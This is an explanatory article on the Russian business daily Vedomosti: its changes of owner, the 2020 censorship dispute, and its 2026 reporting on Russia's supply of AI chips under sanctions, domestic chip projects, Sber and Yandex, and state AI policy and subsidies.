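# Vedomosti, the Russian business daily, on AI and chip sanctions

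## What is Vedomosti, and who has controlled it?

Vedomosti is a Russian-language business daily with its newsroom in Moscow. It covers companies, markets and economic policy, and its technology pages include reporting on how Russian companies get chips for artificial intelligence (AI) despite Western sanctions. Three publishers started it in 1999 as a joint venture: Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal; Pearson, which then owned the Financial Times; and Independent Media, the Dutch entrepreneur Derk Sauer's publishing house, which also published the English-language Moscow Times. In September 2026 the paper ran readers' greetings for the 27th anniversary of its first issue, under the headline *«Ведомости» вас не забудут* (2026), or "Vedomosti will not forget you".

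Vedomosti has always had more influence than its size would suggest. Hobson (2015), in *Russian Owner Wants Modernized Moscow Times, Not Kremlin Stooge*, reported a circulation of about 75,000, a readership of Russia's political and business elite, and years of frequent editorials against President Vladimir Putin. Its main competitors are Kommersant, a daily that the billionaire Alisher Usmanov bought in 2006, and RBC, which runs a newspaper and a large news site. The three have sometimes acted together, as in June 2019, when they all printed "I am (we are) Ivan Golunov" across their front pages in support of an investigative reporter whom the police had arrested. DW's *Russian journalists defy boss over censorship* (2020) includes a photograph of the three pages.

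Kommersant and RBC have had similar troubles. Kommersant's entire political desk walked out in 2019 after the editor fired two journalists over a story about a reshuffle in the upper house of parliament, DW reported a year later. RBC had earlier dismissed its top editors, who blamed Kremlin pressure and went on to found the news site The Bell. *Shrinking Niches for Independent Journalism* (2020), an article in the journal Russian Analytical Digest, treats the events at Vedomosti as one case in this series.

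### From foreign to Russian owners

In 2014, during the confrontation over Ukraine, Russia passed a law barring foreigners from holding more than 20% of a Russian media company from January 1, 2016. When the law passed, Vedomosti was wholly foreign-owned. Its Moscow publisher, Business News Media, belonged to a Cypriot company owned in equal thirds by Dow Jones, Pearson's FT Group and the Finnish publisher Sanoma, which had bought Independent Media in 2005.

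Sanoma was already trying to leave Russia for business reasons. In April 2015 it sold its one-third stake to Demyan Kudryavtsev, an internet entrepreneur who had run the Kommersant publishing house. The stake carried a right of first refusal, so the two remaining owners had to offer him their shares before anyone else. In November they agreed to sell to him, citing the new law in a joint statement, according to DW's *'Vedomosti' foreign shareholders retreat* (2015). Kudryavtsev told The Moscow Times that he had not sought the deal and intended to respect the newsroom's independence. He is an Israeli citizen and could not hold the shares himself, so his wife became the registered owner.

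Accounts still differ on whether he needed the Kremlin's permission to buy the paper. In 2015 he denied asking for it. He has also said he informed Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov and deputy chief of staff Alexey Gromov only as a courtesy. A source close to the owners later told reporters that he had coordinated the purchase with the presidential administration.

The paper still published critical reporting on powerful people under Kudryavtsev. In July 2016 it reported that Igor Sechin, head of the state-controlled oil company Rosneft, was building a house on a $60 million plot in Barvikha, outside Moscow. Sechin sued and won, and that November the court ordered the paper to take the article off its website and destroy the remaining printed copies. The following spring Kudryavtsev replaced the long-serving editor, Tatiana Lysova, with Ilya Bulavinov, who came from state television. *The Story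 of Vedomosti* (Hartog, 2017) describes a sour meeting at which the staff asked why the new editor had to come from there and what would guarantee their independence.

Money was also short. Earnings had fallen by two-thirds between 2008 and 2018, a former manager told Meduza, a Russian news site that operates from abroad. In 2019 the publisher took in 860 million rubles, lost 13 million and owed 810 million.

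### The crisis of 2020

On March 17, 2020, Kudryavtsev and his partners announced that they would sell the paper to Konstantin Zyatkov, a tabloid publisher, and Alexei Golubovich, an investment manager. The deal was preliminary, but the buyers took control the next day. Bulavinov left a month before his contract ended, and Andrei Shmarov, the founder of the magazine Expert, became acting editor-in-chief. Neither the sellers nor the buyers would take responsibility for hiring Shmarov.

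According to Reporters Without Borders' *RSF decries interference in editorial independence at a leading Russian business daily*, Shmarov admitted at his first meeting with the staff that he did not read Vedomosti and did not know its code of conduct, and said he would not oppose shareholders who interfered in journalists' work. On March 30 he changed an unflattering headline on a story about Rosneft. At about ten in the evening on April 12, the website published a column by the economist Konstantin Sonin on how Russians might remember Sechin's years at Rosneft. Shmarov had it deleted shortly after midnight. Meduza then published the column, according to the editor's note to Sonin's *On leadership and hard times*.

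Shmarov then told the newsroom not to publish or mention polls by the Levada Center, an independent pollster that had recently found a fall in Putin's popularity. The paper's media reporter, Kseniya Boletskaya, said publicly that he had also forbidden negative coverage of the constitutional amendments that would let Putin stay in office until 2036, and had threatened to fire anyone who disobeyed. On April 23 senior staff responded with an editorial in the paper criticizing their editor.

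Shmarov told Reuters that he had threatened nobody, that his decisions were his own and that the paper still covered the subjects he had supposedly banned. His account is hard to reconcile with The Bell's *The end of the road for Vedomosti*, which reports that he admitted censoring on the instructions of Kremlin officials. A source in the presidential administration denied any part in choosing him. The evidence for the deletions is much stronger than the evidence about who, if anyone, ordered them.

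### The loan from Rosneft's bank

Golubovich dropped out in late April. On May 12, with the sale still open, journalists from Meduza, Forbes Russia, The Bell and Vedomosti itself published a joint investigation into the paper's finances. Lysova, Golunov and Yakoreva (2020), in *‘Conspiring with these people’*, trace a chain of debt through company accounts and registers:

1. In February 2016 Kudryavtsev's Cypriot company transferred Vedomosti to a new Russian one, Arkan Investment, which also belonged to his wife. Arkan had one employee and 10,000 rubles of capital. It paid with borrowed money, reportedly from Gazprombank, a state-linked bank.
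2. In 2017 a small firm called Konstanta bought up Arkan's debt. It did so with a loan of 28 million euros from the Russian Regional Development Bank, which belongs to Rosneft.
3. Since June 20, 2017, the state companies register has recorded the ownership of Konstanta as pledged to that bank.

The reporters concluded that Rosneft controlled the paper's publisher through debts that no company in the chain could repay. They also cited anonymous sources who said Rosneft's spokesman, Mikhail Leontiev, had helped pick Shmarov. Leontiev called this "just trash".

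Kudryavtsev responded on the television channel Dozhd. He confirmed the loan but said it had not financed the purchase of Vedomosti. He said it was meant for buying or creating other media businesses around the paper, and that he and his partners had looked at a publisher of glossy magazines. He also said that he had paid no attention when his friend Dmitry Bosov, a coal magnate, moved the debt to Rosneft's bank, that no political influence came with it, and that Arkan had repaid everything in 2019. Lysova and Yakoreva (2020), in *‘It sounds silly and lame, but it’s true’*, examined each claim. According to their documents, Arkan borrowed 2.6 billion rubles and immediately spent 1.74 billion of it on acquiring Vedomosti from Kudryavtsev's own offshore company. They had less evidence against his claim about repayment. Arkan's director confirmed that it had settled with Konstanta, but Kudryavtsev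 did not know whether Konstanta had settled with the bank.

The two versions conflict less than they seem to. The loan paid for a transfer between two companies of the same family, at 24.2 million euros for an asset that had cost 10.4 million a few months earlier. It probably did not pay the foreign owners, who had agreed to sell in 2015, before the loan existed. Kudryavtsev is right about the purchase from the foreign owners but, if the accounts are accurate, wrong about the later transfer, which put the paper's owner in debt.

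Nobody has produced a document showing that the shares of Business News Media were themselves pledged, and both its chief executive and Arkan's director said they were not. Rosneft's control of the newsroom is therefore an inference from the debt and from Shmarov's conduct. The inference is reasonable, but most of the detailed accounts come from people with ties to the old Vedomosti. The three people who wrote the investigation had all worked there, Lysova had sat on its board until that March (they disclosed this), and a co-founder of The Bell is another former editor.

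### A new owner, and a rival that lasted eight months

Ivan Yeremin, the founder of a little-known regional news agency called FederalPress, eventually bought the paper. His company Sapport signed the agreement on May 28, 2020, and Zyatkov withdrew. According to Meduza's *Sale of top Russian business newspaper ‘Vedomosti’ complete* (2020), two Vedomosti editors warned in print that Yeremin was known for working closely with officials and publishing material in clients' interests. Yeremin told the newsroom that he respected Shmarov and would not dismiss him just because the staff could not accept him.

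On June 15 the publisher's board made Shmarov's appointment permanent. Five deputy editors resigned the same day: Dmitry Simakov, Boris Safronov, Filipp Sterkin, Kirill Kharatyan and Alexander Gubsky, who had been there since the founding. Safronov told Tétrault-Farber and Zverev of Reuters that they could not work with an editor who had shown he did not care about "rules, standards and principles". More than ten other journalists left. According to Reporters Without Borders' *РБГ осуждают захват контроля над крупной экономической ежедневной газетой* (2020), over fifty of those who stayed, a majority of the newsroom, formed a union branch to demand an end to the censorship. Reporters Without Borders also reported that Shmarov deleted two more published articles on June 30, both about the constitutional vote.

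At least four of the five editors went on to start a competitor, VTimes, with colleagues from the old newsroom and with Sauer as an adviser. The site opened on October 20, 2020, in partnership with The Moscow Times. On May 14, 2021, the Justice Ministry put VTimes, which had its legal seat in the Netherlands, on the register of "foreign agents", a label that brings audits and heavy fines. Three weeks later the editors gave up, and VTimes stopped publishing on June 12. Their farewell in The Moscow Times, *Why We're Closing VTimes, One of Russia's Last Independent News Outlets* (2021), explains that they had studied seven ways of carrying on and that each put their staff at risk of prison. Advertisers did not know how to deal with a foreign agent, and many officials, businesspeople and even analysts were afraid to talk to one, which is perhaps the worse loss for a business paper.

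### Owner and editor since 2021

On May 19, 2021, before VTimes closed, Vedomosti announced that Shmarov was leaving by mutual agreement and that Irina Kazmina would replace him. The Moscow Times' *Chief Editor Leaves Russia's Vedomosti Year After Censorship Row* (2021) reports that she had been deputy director for editorial development at Business News Media and, before that, deputy editor of Forbes Russia, with earlier posts at both Vedomosti and Kommersant. She came from inside the trade, as the staff had wanted in 2020, but many of them had left by then. Kazmina was still editor-in-chief in August 2026.

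Formal ownership changed again in 2022, when the paper passed to Oleg Leonov, a public-relations adviser who had headed FTI Consulting's Moscow office. His formal ownership may not show who has the final say. Kudryavtsev ran the paper for years through shares in his wife's name, and from mid-2018 through shares in the name of a partner's niece, which he made public only in late 2019.

The editorial interventions that Vedomosti staff made public in 2020 concerned Rosneft, Putin and his family, and the constitutional vote, not chips or AI companies. But they show that an owner's editor could remove a finished article overnight, and Russian law has since restricted what any paper in the country can print.

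### Chips, sanctions and a few terms

AI models consist of billions of adjustable numbers, and running one means multiplying and adding very large tables of them. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI accelerator, a chip built or adapted for this work, does thousands at once. The most common kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit), originally designed to draw images on a screen. Compute is the total processing capacity, in chips and data centres, that a company or country has for training and inference. In training, a developer builds a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors, which for the largest models takes thousands of linked accelerators weeks or months. In inference, the finished model answers questions and its numbers no longer change. A single answer takes very little compute, but the total grows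 with every user, and the work can run on smaller or older groups of chips. A country short of accelerators may therefore be able to run models that it would struggle to train.

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods to a country or buyer, or require a licence for it. The United States and its allies apply them to advanced chips bound for Russia. Russia has responded by allowing parallel imports of goods on an official list, which means a trader can bring branded goods in through a third country without the manufacturer's consent. Even when the customer in Moscow is buying legally, the dealer abroad who sends the shipment can be committing a crime.

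## What does Vedomosti report about Russia's supply of AI chips?

Vedomosti has covered three ways for Russian companies to get AI accelerators despite sanctions: importing Nvidia hardware through third countries, switching to Chinese chips, and designing chips in Russia. Its 2026 articles give little reason to expect any of them to end the shortage before about 2030. Reuters and the Russian technology press mostly support this view, and the technology press also reports current Nvidia server prices in Russia.

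### Western controls since 2022

The United States introduced the main controls on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. From then on, exporters needed a licence to send Russia semiconductors, computers and many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The European Union, Britain, Japan and other allies adopted similar rules. Nvidia, the American company whose accelerators most AI developers use, stopped selling to Russia that March. In August the US government told the company to get a licence before sending its best data-centre chips, the A100 and the new H100, to Russia or China. In October 2023 the United States extended the licence rule for advanced chips to more than 40 other countries, partly to stop buyers there from reselling them.

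Russia legalized parallel imports in the spring of 2022 but has since narrowed them. On May 27, 2026, it removed some computer equipment and storage devices from brands such as Intel, Samsung and HP from the list of goods allowed in this way. That October CNews, a Russian technology news site, reported that an order from the Ministry of Industry and Trade limiting imports of components had caused a shortage of memory and other hardware. Data centres suffered most, and officials were urgently working on exemptions.

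### Nvidia servers through third countries

In October 2026 Vedomosti ran an interview with Artyom Karanovich, the AI director of the IT company Reksoft. He said that direct deliveries from Nvidia had stopped and that Nvidia kept tightening its control over parallel imports. The interview is partner material, which a newspaper publishes for or with a company, and Reksoft is setting up a laboratory to help clients move to other chips. But people who buy servers and rent them out described the same problem that month and gave figures.

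*Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* (Antipov, 2026) cites Oleg Lyubimov, executive director of the Russian cloud company Selectel. He estimates that servers with Nvidia accelerators for current AI models cost Russian customers at least $1 million, while similar systems cost $450,000–500,000 in the United States. He says Nvidia began tracking shipments more closely in mid-2026. Traders can still get the servers into Russia, but evading the controls has become more expensive.

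Ordinary servers have also more than doubled in price since October 2025, mostly because memory modules have become five to seven times more expensive worldwide. Memory used to account for 20–25% of a server's cost, so that increase alone would make a server 1.8 to 2.5 times as expensive, even without sanctions. The at least twofold gap between the American and Russian prices of an AI server is a better measure of what the controls cost Russian buyers.

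The rise in hardware prices has so far had little effect on customers who rent computing power. Lyubimov estimated that cloud tariffs rose 10–15% over the year, and the head of a data-centre association said many services still run on hardware bought before prices rose. As providers replace it, their customers will probably pay more.

The evidence on volumes is weaker. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites data from the Russian firm Kodik that parallel imports of GPU servers fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, while delivery times grew from two months to six. A roughly hundredfold fall is hard to reconcile with an estimate Antipov took from another cloud provider, Reg.Oblako, that accelerator prices had about doubled over the year. Such a fall should have raised prices much more, unless most buyers gave up or turned to renting. Perhaps Kodik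 counted only the part of the market it can see.

If the figure is even roughly right, though, parallel imports no longer bring Russia enough chips to train large models. An AI server of this kind usually holds eight accelerators, so 90 servers would bring in about 700, well short of the thousands needed to train the largest models.

A Reuters report of November 26, 2026, published by AsiaOne as *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), says more bluntly that US sanctions have halted Russia's imports of the American chips needed to train AI models. "Halted" is a little too strong if Selectel can still quote a price for them. The Russian server maker Yadro also presumably obtained a few of Nvidia's H200 accelerators, since it announced in February 2026 that its machines ran stably with up to four of them (www1.ru, 2026).

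The routes have become riskier for dealers. Zuhair's *Russia Is Reportedly Getting Access To NVIDIA’s High-End AI Chips* described an earlier route, in which H100 chips allegedly reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. According to Tom's Hardware, Washington tightened enforcement in late 2025, and in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia servers to China. Taiwan and Malaysia also opened investigations, and the re-export routes closed. These cases concern Chinese buyers, but Russian buyers depend on the same kind of middleman. Prices in China have also risen to a similar level, with one server that used to cost nearly $400,000 now selling there for over $1.1 million.

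An earlier Vedomosti report covers servers in general. According to Atlex's *Server market for the public sector*, Vedomosti used procurement data from the analytics system Tenderplan and found that state buyers' purchases of Lenovo, IBM and Hitachi servers fell by a factor of 2.6 in January–May 2025 compared with a year before. Russian brands were growing fast. These figures are weak evidence about the supply of AI chips, because a Russian-branded server can contain Nvidia accelerators, as Yadro's does.

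Russian companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them. After Ukrainian drones attacked data centres in Russia, Putin signed a new decree that lets companies use data centres abroad with the security services' permission. AsiaOne reports that the Kazakh bank Freedom Holding said in October it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and that Kazakhstan's president told Putin in November that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. Nobody has shown that Russian companies will be able to use those servers. The bank's owner, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut business ties with the country.

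### Chinese chips

On August 20, 2026, Vedomosti reported that systems with Chinese GPUs might reach the Russian market in 2027 (*ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году*, 2026). In these systems, called PAKs, a Russian supplier sells the hardware and software together as a ready-made unit. According to the article's subtitle, people in the market do not yet expect them to replace Nvidia on a large scale. On the same day, Rubytech, which makes PAKs, announced that it had finished testing Russian language models on Chinese GPUs, according to CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026).

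Software is a large part of the difficulty. Developers rarely program an accelerator directly. They use general AI tools that rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, for thousands of ready-made routines suited to Nvidia's chips. A chip from another maker needs its own version of each routine that a model uses. If one is missing, the model may not run, and if one is badly written, the model runs slowly. Many Chinese makers offer partial CUDA compatibility, so engineers have to find and fix the gaps for each model.

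The chip also needs a driver, the program through which the operating system controls it. Karanovich told Vedomosti that Chinese GPUs do not work properly with Russian operating systems, in particular Astra Linux, which many operators of critical infrastructure use. He also said that the chips come without English documentation or the technical support that Russian customers are used to, and that most of the makers are only five to ten years old. Reksoft has a commercial interest in describing these problems, since its laboratory will sell solutions to them, but Karanovich's account is consistent with the caution in the paper's August report. He still considers Chinese chips the quickest practical option for Russian business.

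Sber, the technology group around the state-controlled bank Sberbank, is Russia's largest AI developer and has tried this option. It makes GigaChat, a family of language models and a chatbot. Its chief executive, German Gref, went to China with Putin in May 2026 and told Russian state television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. He did not say which ones. Bryanski of Reuters pointed out that Sber would have to compete for Chinese chips with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which were rushing to order Huawei's Ascend 950, the most advanced Chinese accelerator, though it still trails Nvidia's H200. In November a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they had been inconclusive.

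Competition from Chinese buyers has probably grown since then. In early November CNews reported that hundreds of thousands of H200 accelerators were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not allow them into mainland China. As long as Chinese internet companies cannot get them, they have more reason to buy everything Huawei can make. Later that month CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026) compared the available Chinese accelerators and described a real "microchip hunger" among Russian companies. Vedomosti's sources have so far judged the market better than Gref did, though his hope and the August report do not strictly conflict, since one large buyer might still get a shipment while the rest of the market waits.

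### The request for 15 billion rubles

Vedomosti published its most detailed report on Russian-designed chips on October 15, 2026, under a headline about the cost of a domestic AI chip. It said a prototype was planned for 2030. Lenta.ru, a large news site, and Kommersant both retold the article that day, and the details below come from their versions.

A working group on support measures for AI approved the request. Its members come from IT companies, industry associations, and federal and regional government, so officials took part in what the headlines presented as a request from business. Lenta.ru's *Российский бизнес попросил денег на создание конкурента чипов Nvidia* (2026) sets out the terms. About 15 billion rubles ($179 million at that day's rate) would go to developers of AI chips, accelerators and servers, who could spend it on research, prototypes, testing and adapting software.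 The Ministry of Industry and Trade would be responsible for the subsidies, together with the digital development and finance ministries. The government would issue a separate decree or change its existing rules on electronics subsidies.

Kommersant reports that the group also sent its proposals to the tax service, the economy ministry, the presidential administration and the regions. The money could come from private investors as well as the federal budget, but in October the proposal had no funding and no payout date.

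The sum is also small. At Selectel's price of $1 million per server, it would buy fewer than 180 Nvidia servers. In January 2026 Sber paid nearly twice as much, 27 billion rubles, for 41.9% of the Russian chipmaker Element.

Three firms already have something to build on:

- Baikal Electronics, which designs processors, has a project called Baikal-AI.
- Modul, a research centre, has its own chip architecture, NeuroMatrix.
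- Haitek makes inference chips.

Baikal's chief executive, Andrei Evdokimov, agreed that Haitek had achieved the best results so far. His agreement carries some weight because Baikal competes with Haitek. He said the advantage of Baikal's chips was their compatibility with CUDA.

www1.ru's *Russian Answer to Nvidia* describes two planned Baikal chips. The smaller, the E1000, would use no more than 30 watts and go into industrial machines, vehicles and monitoring systems. The D1000 is a data-centre accelerator with up to 64 gigabytes of memory and a price of about $10,000. Baikal expects it to do 1,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the compact format in which many models now run, and half as many with 16-bit numbers. For comparison, the H100 does about twice as much in both formats and has 80 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia launched it in 2022. Even if Baikal meets every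 target, the D1000 will arrive with about half the speed of a chip that is by then seven or eight years old. At $10,000 it could still find buyers.

The target dates refer to different stages:

| Date | What should exist by then | Whose target |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Test samples, if the project gets money | Baikal, according to Lenta.ru |
| 2029–2030 | Baikal's chips on the market | Baikal, according to www1.ru |
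| 2030 | A prototype that can compete with Nvidia | The working group, according to Lenta.ru and Kommersant |

Baikal hopes to be selling chips at about the time when the group that requested the money expects a prototype. Its plan allows only a year or two between the first samples and sales, and the schedule starts when someone funds the project. Karanovich mentioned Russian manufacturers who promise AI cards within one or two years, but he expected those cards to match older generations such as the A100, released in 2020.

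A working prototype shows that the design is sound, but to sell the chip in quantity, its developer needs a factory that can make it and enough working chips from each batch to keep the price down. Russia has no factory for advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC, which used to make Baikal's processors, stopped serving Russian customers in 2022. The developer must also design boards and servers, secure fast memory, write drivers and CUDA-compatible routines that work for more than a few test models, and support customers for years. The 15 billion rubles would cover some of the software work, but neither retelling mentions money for a production line.

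The record of such projects also gives reason for caution. In October 2024 the manufacturer Fplus announced servers with Modul's accelerators for the following year and an output of up to 35,000 accelerators annually, www1.ru (2024) reported. They were meant to replace Nvidia products, though mainly for image recognition and confidential data, where security matters more than speed. Two years later a working group under a government subcommittee proposed allowing foreign GPUs in critical infrastructure and state systems because Russian ones were lacking, according to CNews. In May 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Trade demanded a further examination of Irtysh, a supposedly Russian processor, because it suspected a complete copy of a Chinese Loongson chip.

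### The case for inference chips

On July 2, 2026, Vedomosti addressed whether Russia should try to copy Nvidia, reporting on a review by the technology committee of the Russian RISC-V Alliance. The alliance promotes chips that use RISC-V, an open set of basic processor instructions that anyone may use without paying for a licence. The committee sees little chance of Russia catching up in general-purpose GPUs for training large models and considers specialized inference chips for industry and robotics more promising.

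The argument starts from the fact that the computing speed of Nvidia's GPUs has grown faster than their memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel between memory and processor. Between 2012 and 2022, their speed at 64-bit calculations rose 80-fold, or about 55% a year, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, or about 33% a year. To run at full speed, a 2022 chip therefore has to do about 4.7 times (80 divided by 17) as many calculations with each piece of data it fetches as a 2012 chip did. AI models mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, for which Nvidia's speed grew even faster, so the gap is probably larger for AI.

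During training, a chip fetches some of the model's numbers and applies them to a large batch of text before fetching more. The speed of its arithmetic therefore matters a great deal, which is where Nvidia is strongest.

Inference for a single user, by contrast, is limited mainly by memory speed. Roughly speaking, a chip running a model with 7 billion one-byte numbers has to read all 7 gigabytes from memory for every word it produces, and it does only about two operations with each number. If the memory delivers 700 gigabytes a second, the chip can produce at most 100 words a second, however fast its arithmetic is. A designer who cannot match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips loses little here and can concentrate on short delays, low power consumption and a good fit with one kind of machine.

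This works best for industrial uses, such as a robot or a camera on a production line, which send one request at a time and need the answer at once. They can also use small models that fit into cheaper memory, which is an advantage because the price of high-bandwidth memory rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, by the committee's figures. A large chatbot service, by contrast, can process many users' requests together, which makes arithmetic speed important again and favours chips like Nvidia's.

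The Alliance has an interest in this conclusion, since RISC-V suits makers of specialized chips. The reasoning is still sound, but following it would lead into a different market and would not solve the shortage facing Sber and other developers of large models. Inference chips also need memory and a factory to make them. The committee's view applies better to Haitek's products and Baikal's E1000 than to the D1000 or the idea of a rival to Nvidia.

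Sber's own chip project is aimed at inference too. On November 28, 2026, the group presented a prototype processor that uses light for some of its mathematical operations, which could save energy. Kommersant reported two days later that the prototype does over 1 trillion operations a second at 600 MHz. That is about a thousandth of what Baikal claims for the D1000, although the two companies may be counting different kinds of operation. Sber described an earlier version at the St Petersburg economic forum that year. It did over 1 billion matrix multiplications a second, and its optical core used 30% less energy than electronic equivalents.

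Sber also wants to take part in chip manufacturing. It raised its stake in Element to 49.8% in the summer of 2026, and the company that holds the stake became the United Microelectronics Company. Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said this company should unite the country's chip production and move to a full production cycle. For now, AsiaOne reports, Russia makes no advanced chips and trains its AI models on supercomputers that date from before the war.

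## What does Vedomosti report about Sber, Yandex and state AI policy?

Vedomosti covers Sber and Yandex, Russia's two main developers of AI models, mostly as businesses, reporting on their launches, possible state aid and losses. In September 2026 it reported that three ministries had provisionally agreed on tax deductions and subsidies for Russian AI. The deductions would mainly suit large, profitable companies, and two months later the digital ministry was still discussing how to help small ones. In October the paper covered a week of drone attacks on Sber and Yandex data centres.

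### Two companies and their models

Sber can pay for AI research out of banking income, since Sberbank made a net profit of about 1.6 trillion rubles in 2024. It uses its GigaChat models in its own services and a public chatbot, and sells other companies access to them. Yandex started as a search engine and now also runs taxi, delivery, advertising and cloud businesses. It had revenue of about 1.1 trillion rubles in 2024. Its language models power its voice assistant Alice, which it now markets as Alice AI. Both figures come from the companies' accounts and indicate what each group can afford to spend on AI, but they cover all of its businesses and don't separate out income from AI.

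Sber and Yandex often release new versions of their AI models. Sostav, a news site for the advertising trade, reported on September 10, 2026 that Sber had presented GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Yandex released a business version of Alice AI at about the same time. ServerNews, a Russian site about data-centre hardware, said in a headline that an experimental Yandex model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, was ahead of its foreign equivalents. That claim depends heavily on which foreign models count as equivalents.

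Outside measures are less favourable, though the available ones are old or indirect. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China, three from Europe (all French) and none from Russia. In June 2026 Yandex's three supercomputers ranked 101st, 134th and 161st on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest declared machines. Many AI companies never submit their clusters to that list, so Yandex is probably further behind than its ranks suggest.

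Russian developers also build on foreign models. In February 2025 Yandex disclosed that it had started training its YandexGPT 5 Pro from the published weights of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On October 9, 2026, Vedomosti carried a report that Sberbank had described open models, which anyone may download and adapt, as a tool for influencing the world market. The use of such models has since become a legal question in Russia.

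### National targets and the AI law

Putin approved a national AI strategy by decree in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The revised version sets targets for 2030, among them:

| Measure | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined power of supercomputers in Russia | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop |
| Organisations' yearly spending on AI | 123 billion rubles | 850 billion rubles |
| AI specialists graduating each year | 3,000 | 15,500 |
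| Citizens who trust AI | 55% | 80% |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The first target requires about 14 times the computing power of 2022, and Russian companies would have to find the chips for it under the conditions described in the previous section.

The strategy sets goals but gives companies no rights. Parliament addressed this in July 2026, when the State Duma, the lower house, passed a government bill on AI at its first reading on July 7 and at its second and third readings the next day. On July 9 Vedomosti reported the vote under the headline "AI written into law" and described "sovereign" and "national" models as the basis of the law.

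The June draft defined a sovereign model as one that a Russian legal entity creates entirely by itself and runs on infrastructure in Russia, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). A national model could contain open-source components, but the key development had to be Russian. Only models with one of these labels could claim state support or be used in critical infrastructure. If the final text keeps these definitions, a model that began as Qwen could at best be national, and officials would have to decide how much later training makes the "key development" Russian.

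A developer that wants either label must also get confirmation that its model complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Linux.org.ru, a programmers' forum, called this requirement in Article 6 the law's most unusual feature. An inspector would probably struggle to check it, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Where the law will require a national or sovereign model, organisations that already use another one may keep it until September 1, 2032.

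The drafters dropped or postponed much of what companies had feared. They removed mandatory labelling of AI-generated content from the June draft, and the government put off rules on copyright, data centres, training on protected data and liability for a model's output. Once the upper house and Putin had approved the law, most of it was to take effect on September 1, 2026, and the rest on March 1, 2027. The law is a framework, so the government will write most of the working rules.

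A fairly small group of officials makes the decisions on AI policy. Putin sets the strategy. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, oversaw the bill, and the digital ministry under Maksut Shadaev will probably be the regulator. A working group under the government's subcommittee on AI prepares support measures, but anything that costs money also needs the finance ministry's approval. A similar working group produced the request for 15 billion rubles for Russian chips.

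### The tax deductions and subsidies of September 2026

Vedomosti first reported on September 2 that officials were discussing tax breaks for developers of Russian models. BFM.ru, the site of a Moscow business radio station, retold the list:

- a deduction from profit tax
- a rule letting developers count their research costs at more than face value when they calculate taxable profit
- a cut in social contributions to 7.6% of wages, and in some cases to zero

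The last of these would help an unprofitable company, because employers pay social contributions on wages whether or not they make a profit. It was not one of the two measures Vedomosti described nine days later.

The second article, on September 11, relied on unnamed sources familiar with the discussion. They said the digital, economy and finance ministries had provisionally agreed on a tax deduction for companies that create their own models and a subsidy for small and medium-sized businesses that buy Russian AI products. These details come from Sostav's retelling, *Разработчикам российского ИИ предоставят субсидии и налоговые льготы* (2026). The digital ministry confirmed only that the working group was still preparing measures to support demand.

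According to CNews, the deduction is meant for makers of national and sovereign "large foundation models", so who can claim it would also depend on the labels in the AI law. A company could deduct up to 20 billion rubles in total by 2030 if it invested at least five times as much of its own money, which means 100 billion rubles for the full deduction.

Vedomosti said under its headline that only profitable companies would be able to recover what they had invested. A deduction reduces a company's profit tax, and a loss-making company owes none. A startup that spends all its income on engineers and rented accelerators would therefore get nothing in the years when it most needs cash.

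Even a company with a modest profit could not deduct the full 20 billion rubles. The deduction comes out of the regional part of profit tax, which is 17% of a company's profit. To owe 20 billion rubles of that tax, a company needs about 118 billion rubles in taxable profit over the whole period (20 divided by 0.17). Sberbank earns about that much in a month. The five-to-one rule also limits the deduction to a fifth of the investment, so a company can recover at most that share.

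The regions would decide which costs count. Moscow 24, a city television channel, reported that Moscow accounts for about 90% of this spending, so in practice the Moscow city government would set the terms and bear most of the cost. Experts quoted in Sostav's retelling warned that a narrow list of eligible costs would mainly benefit large companies that build foundation models. With these thresholds, those companies might still get most of the benefit even if the list were broader.

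The second measure is a subsidy. A developer would give a small business a discount on Russian software with AI functions, or on a package of hardware and software, and the state would repay the developer. The subsidy would cover up to 100% of the price in the first year, 50% in the second and 25% in the third, up to a limit of 200,000 rubles (about $2,400) per client per year.

For a subscription costing 160,000 rubles a year, the state would pay 160,000 rubles in the first year, 80,000 in the second and 40,000 in the third. That is 280,000 of the 480,000 rubles due over three years, or 58%. For a product costing a million rubles a year, the cap applies every year and the state's share falls to 20%. The scheme is plainly meant for cheap, ready-made services such as a chatbot for a shop's website.

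This is why Vedomosti wrote that aid would depend on concrete deployments. A developer with a promising model but no customers would have no discounts to claim back. The state can check a signed contract more easily than the quality of a research project, and the falling rate gives clients a reason to drop a product they don't use. The scheme is weakest in the first year, when the client may pay nothing and the developer still gets the full price, so the two could sign a contract that neither takes seriously.

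### What the government has adopted since

The clearest adopted measure concerns grants. Kommersant reported, also on September 11, that the government had changed its rules for funding important IT projects that replace foreign software. The maximum grant rose to 80% of a project's cost for work based on Russian AI and for projects at defence companies. Applicants can now promise either a certain revenue or sales of the finished product to other customers. The government relaxed the rules because applications in the previous round had not fully met its criteria. A grant can help a company without profits, but the company still has to find the remaining 20%.

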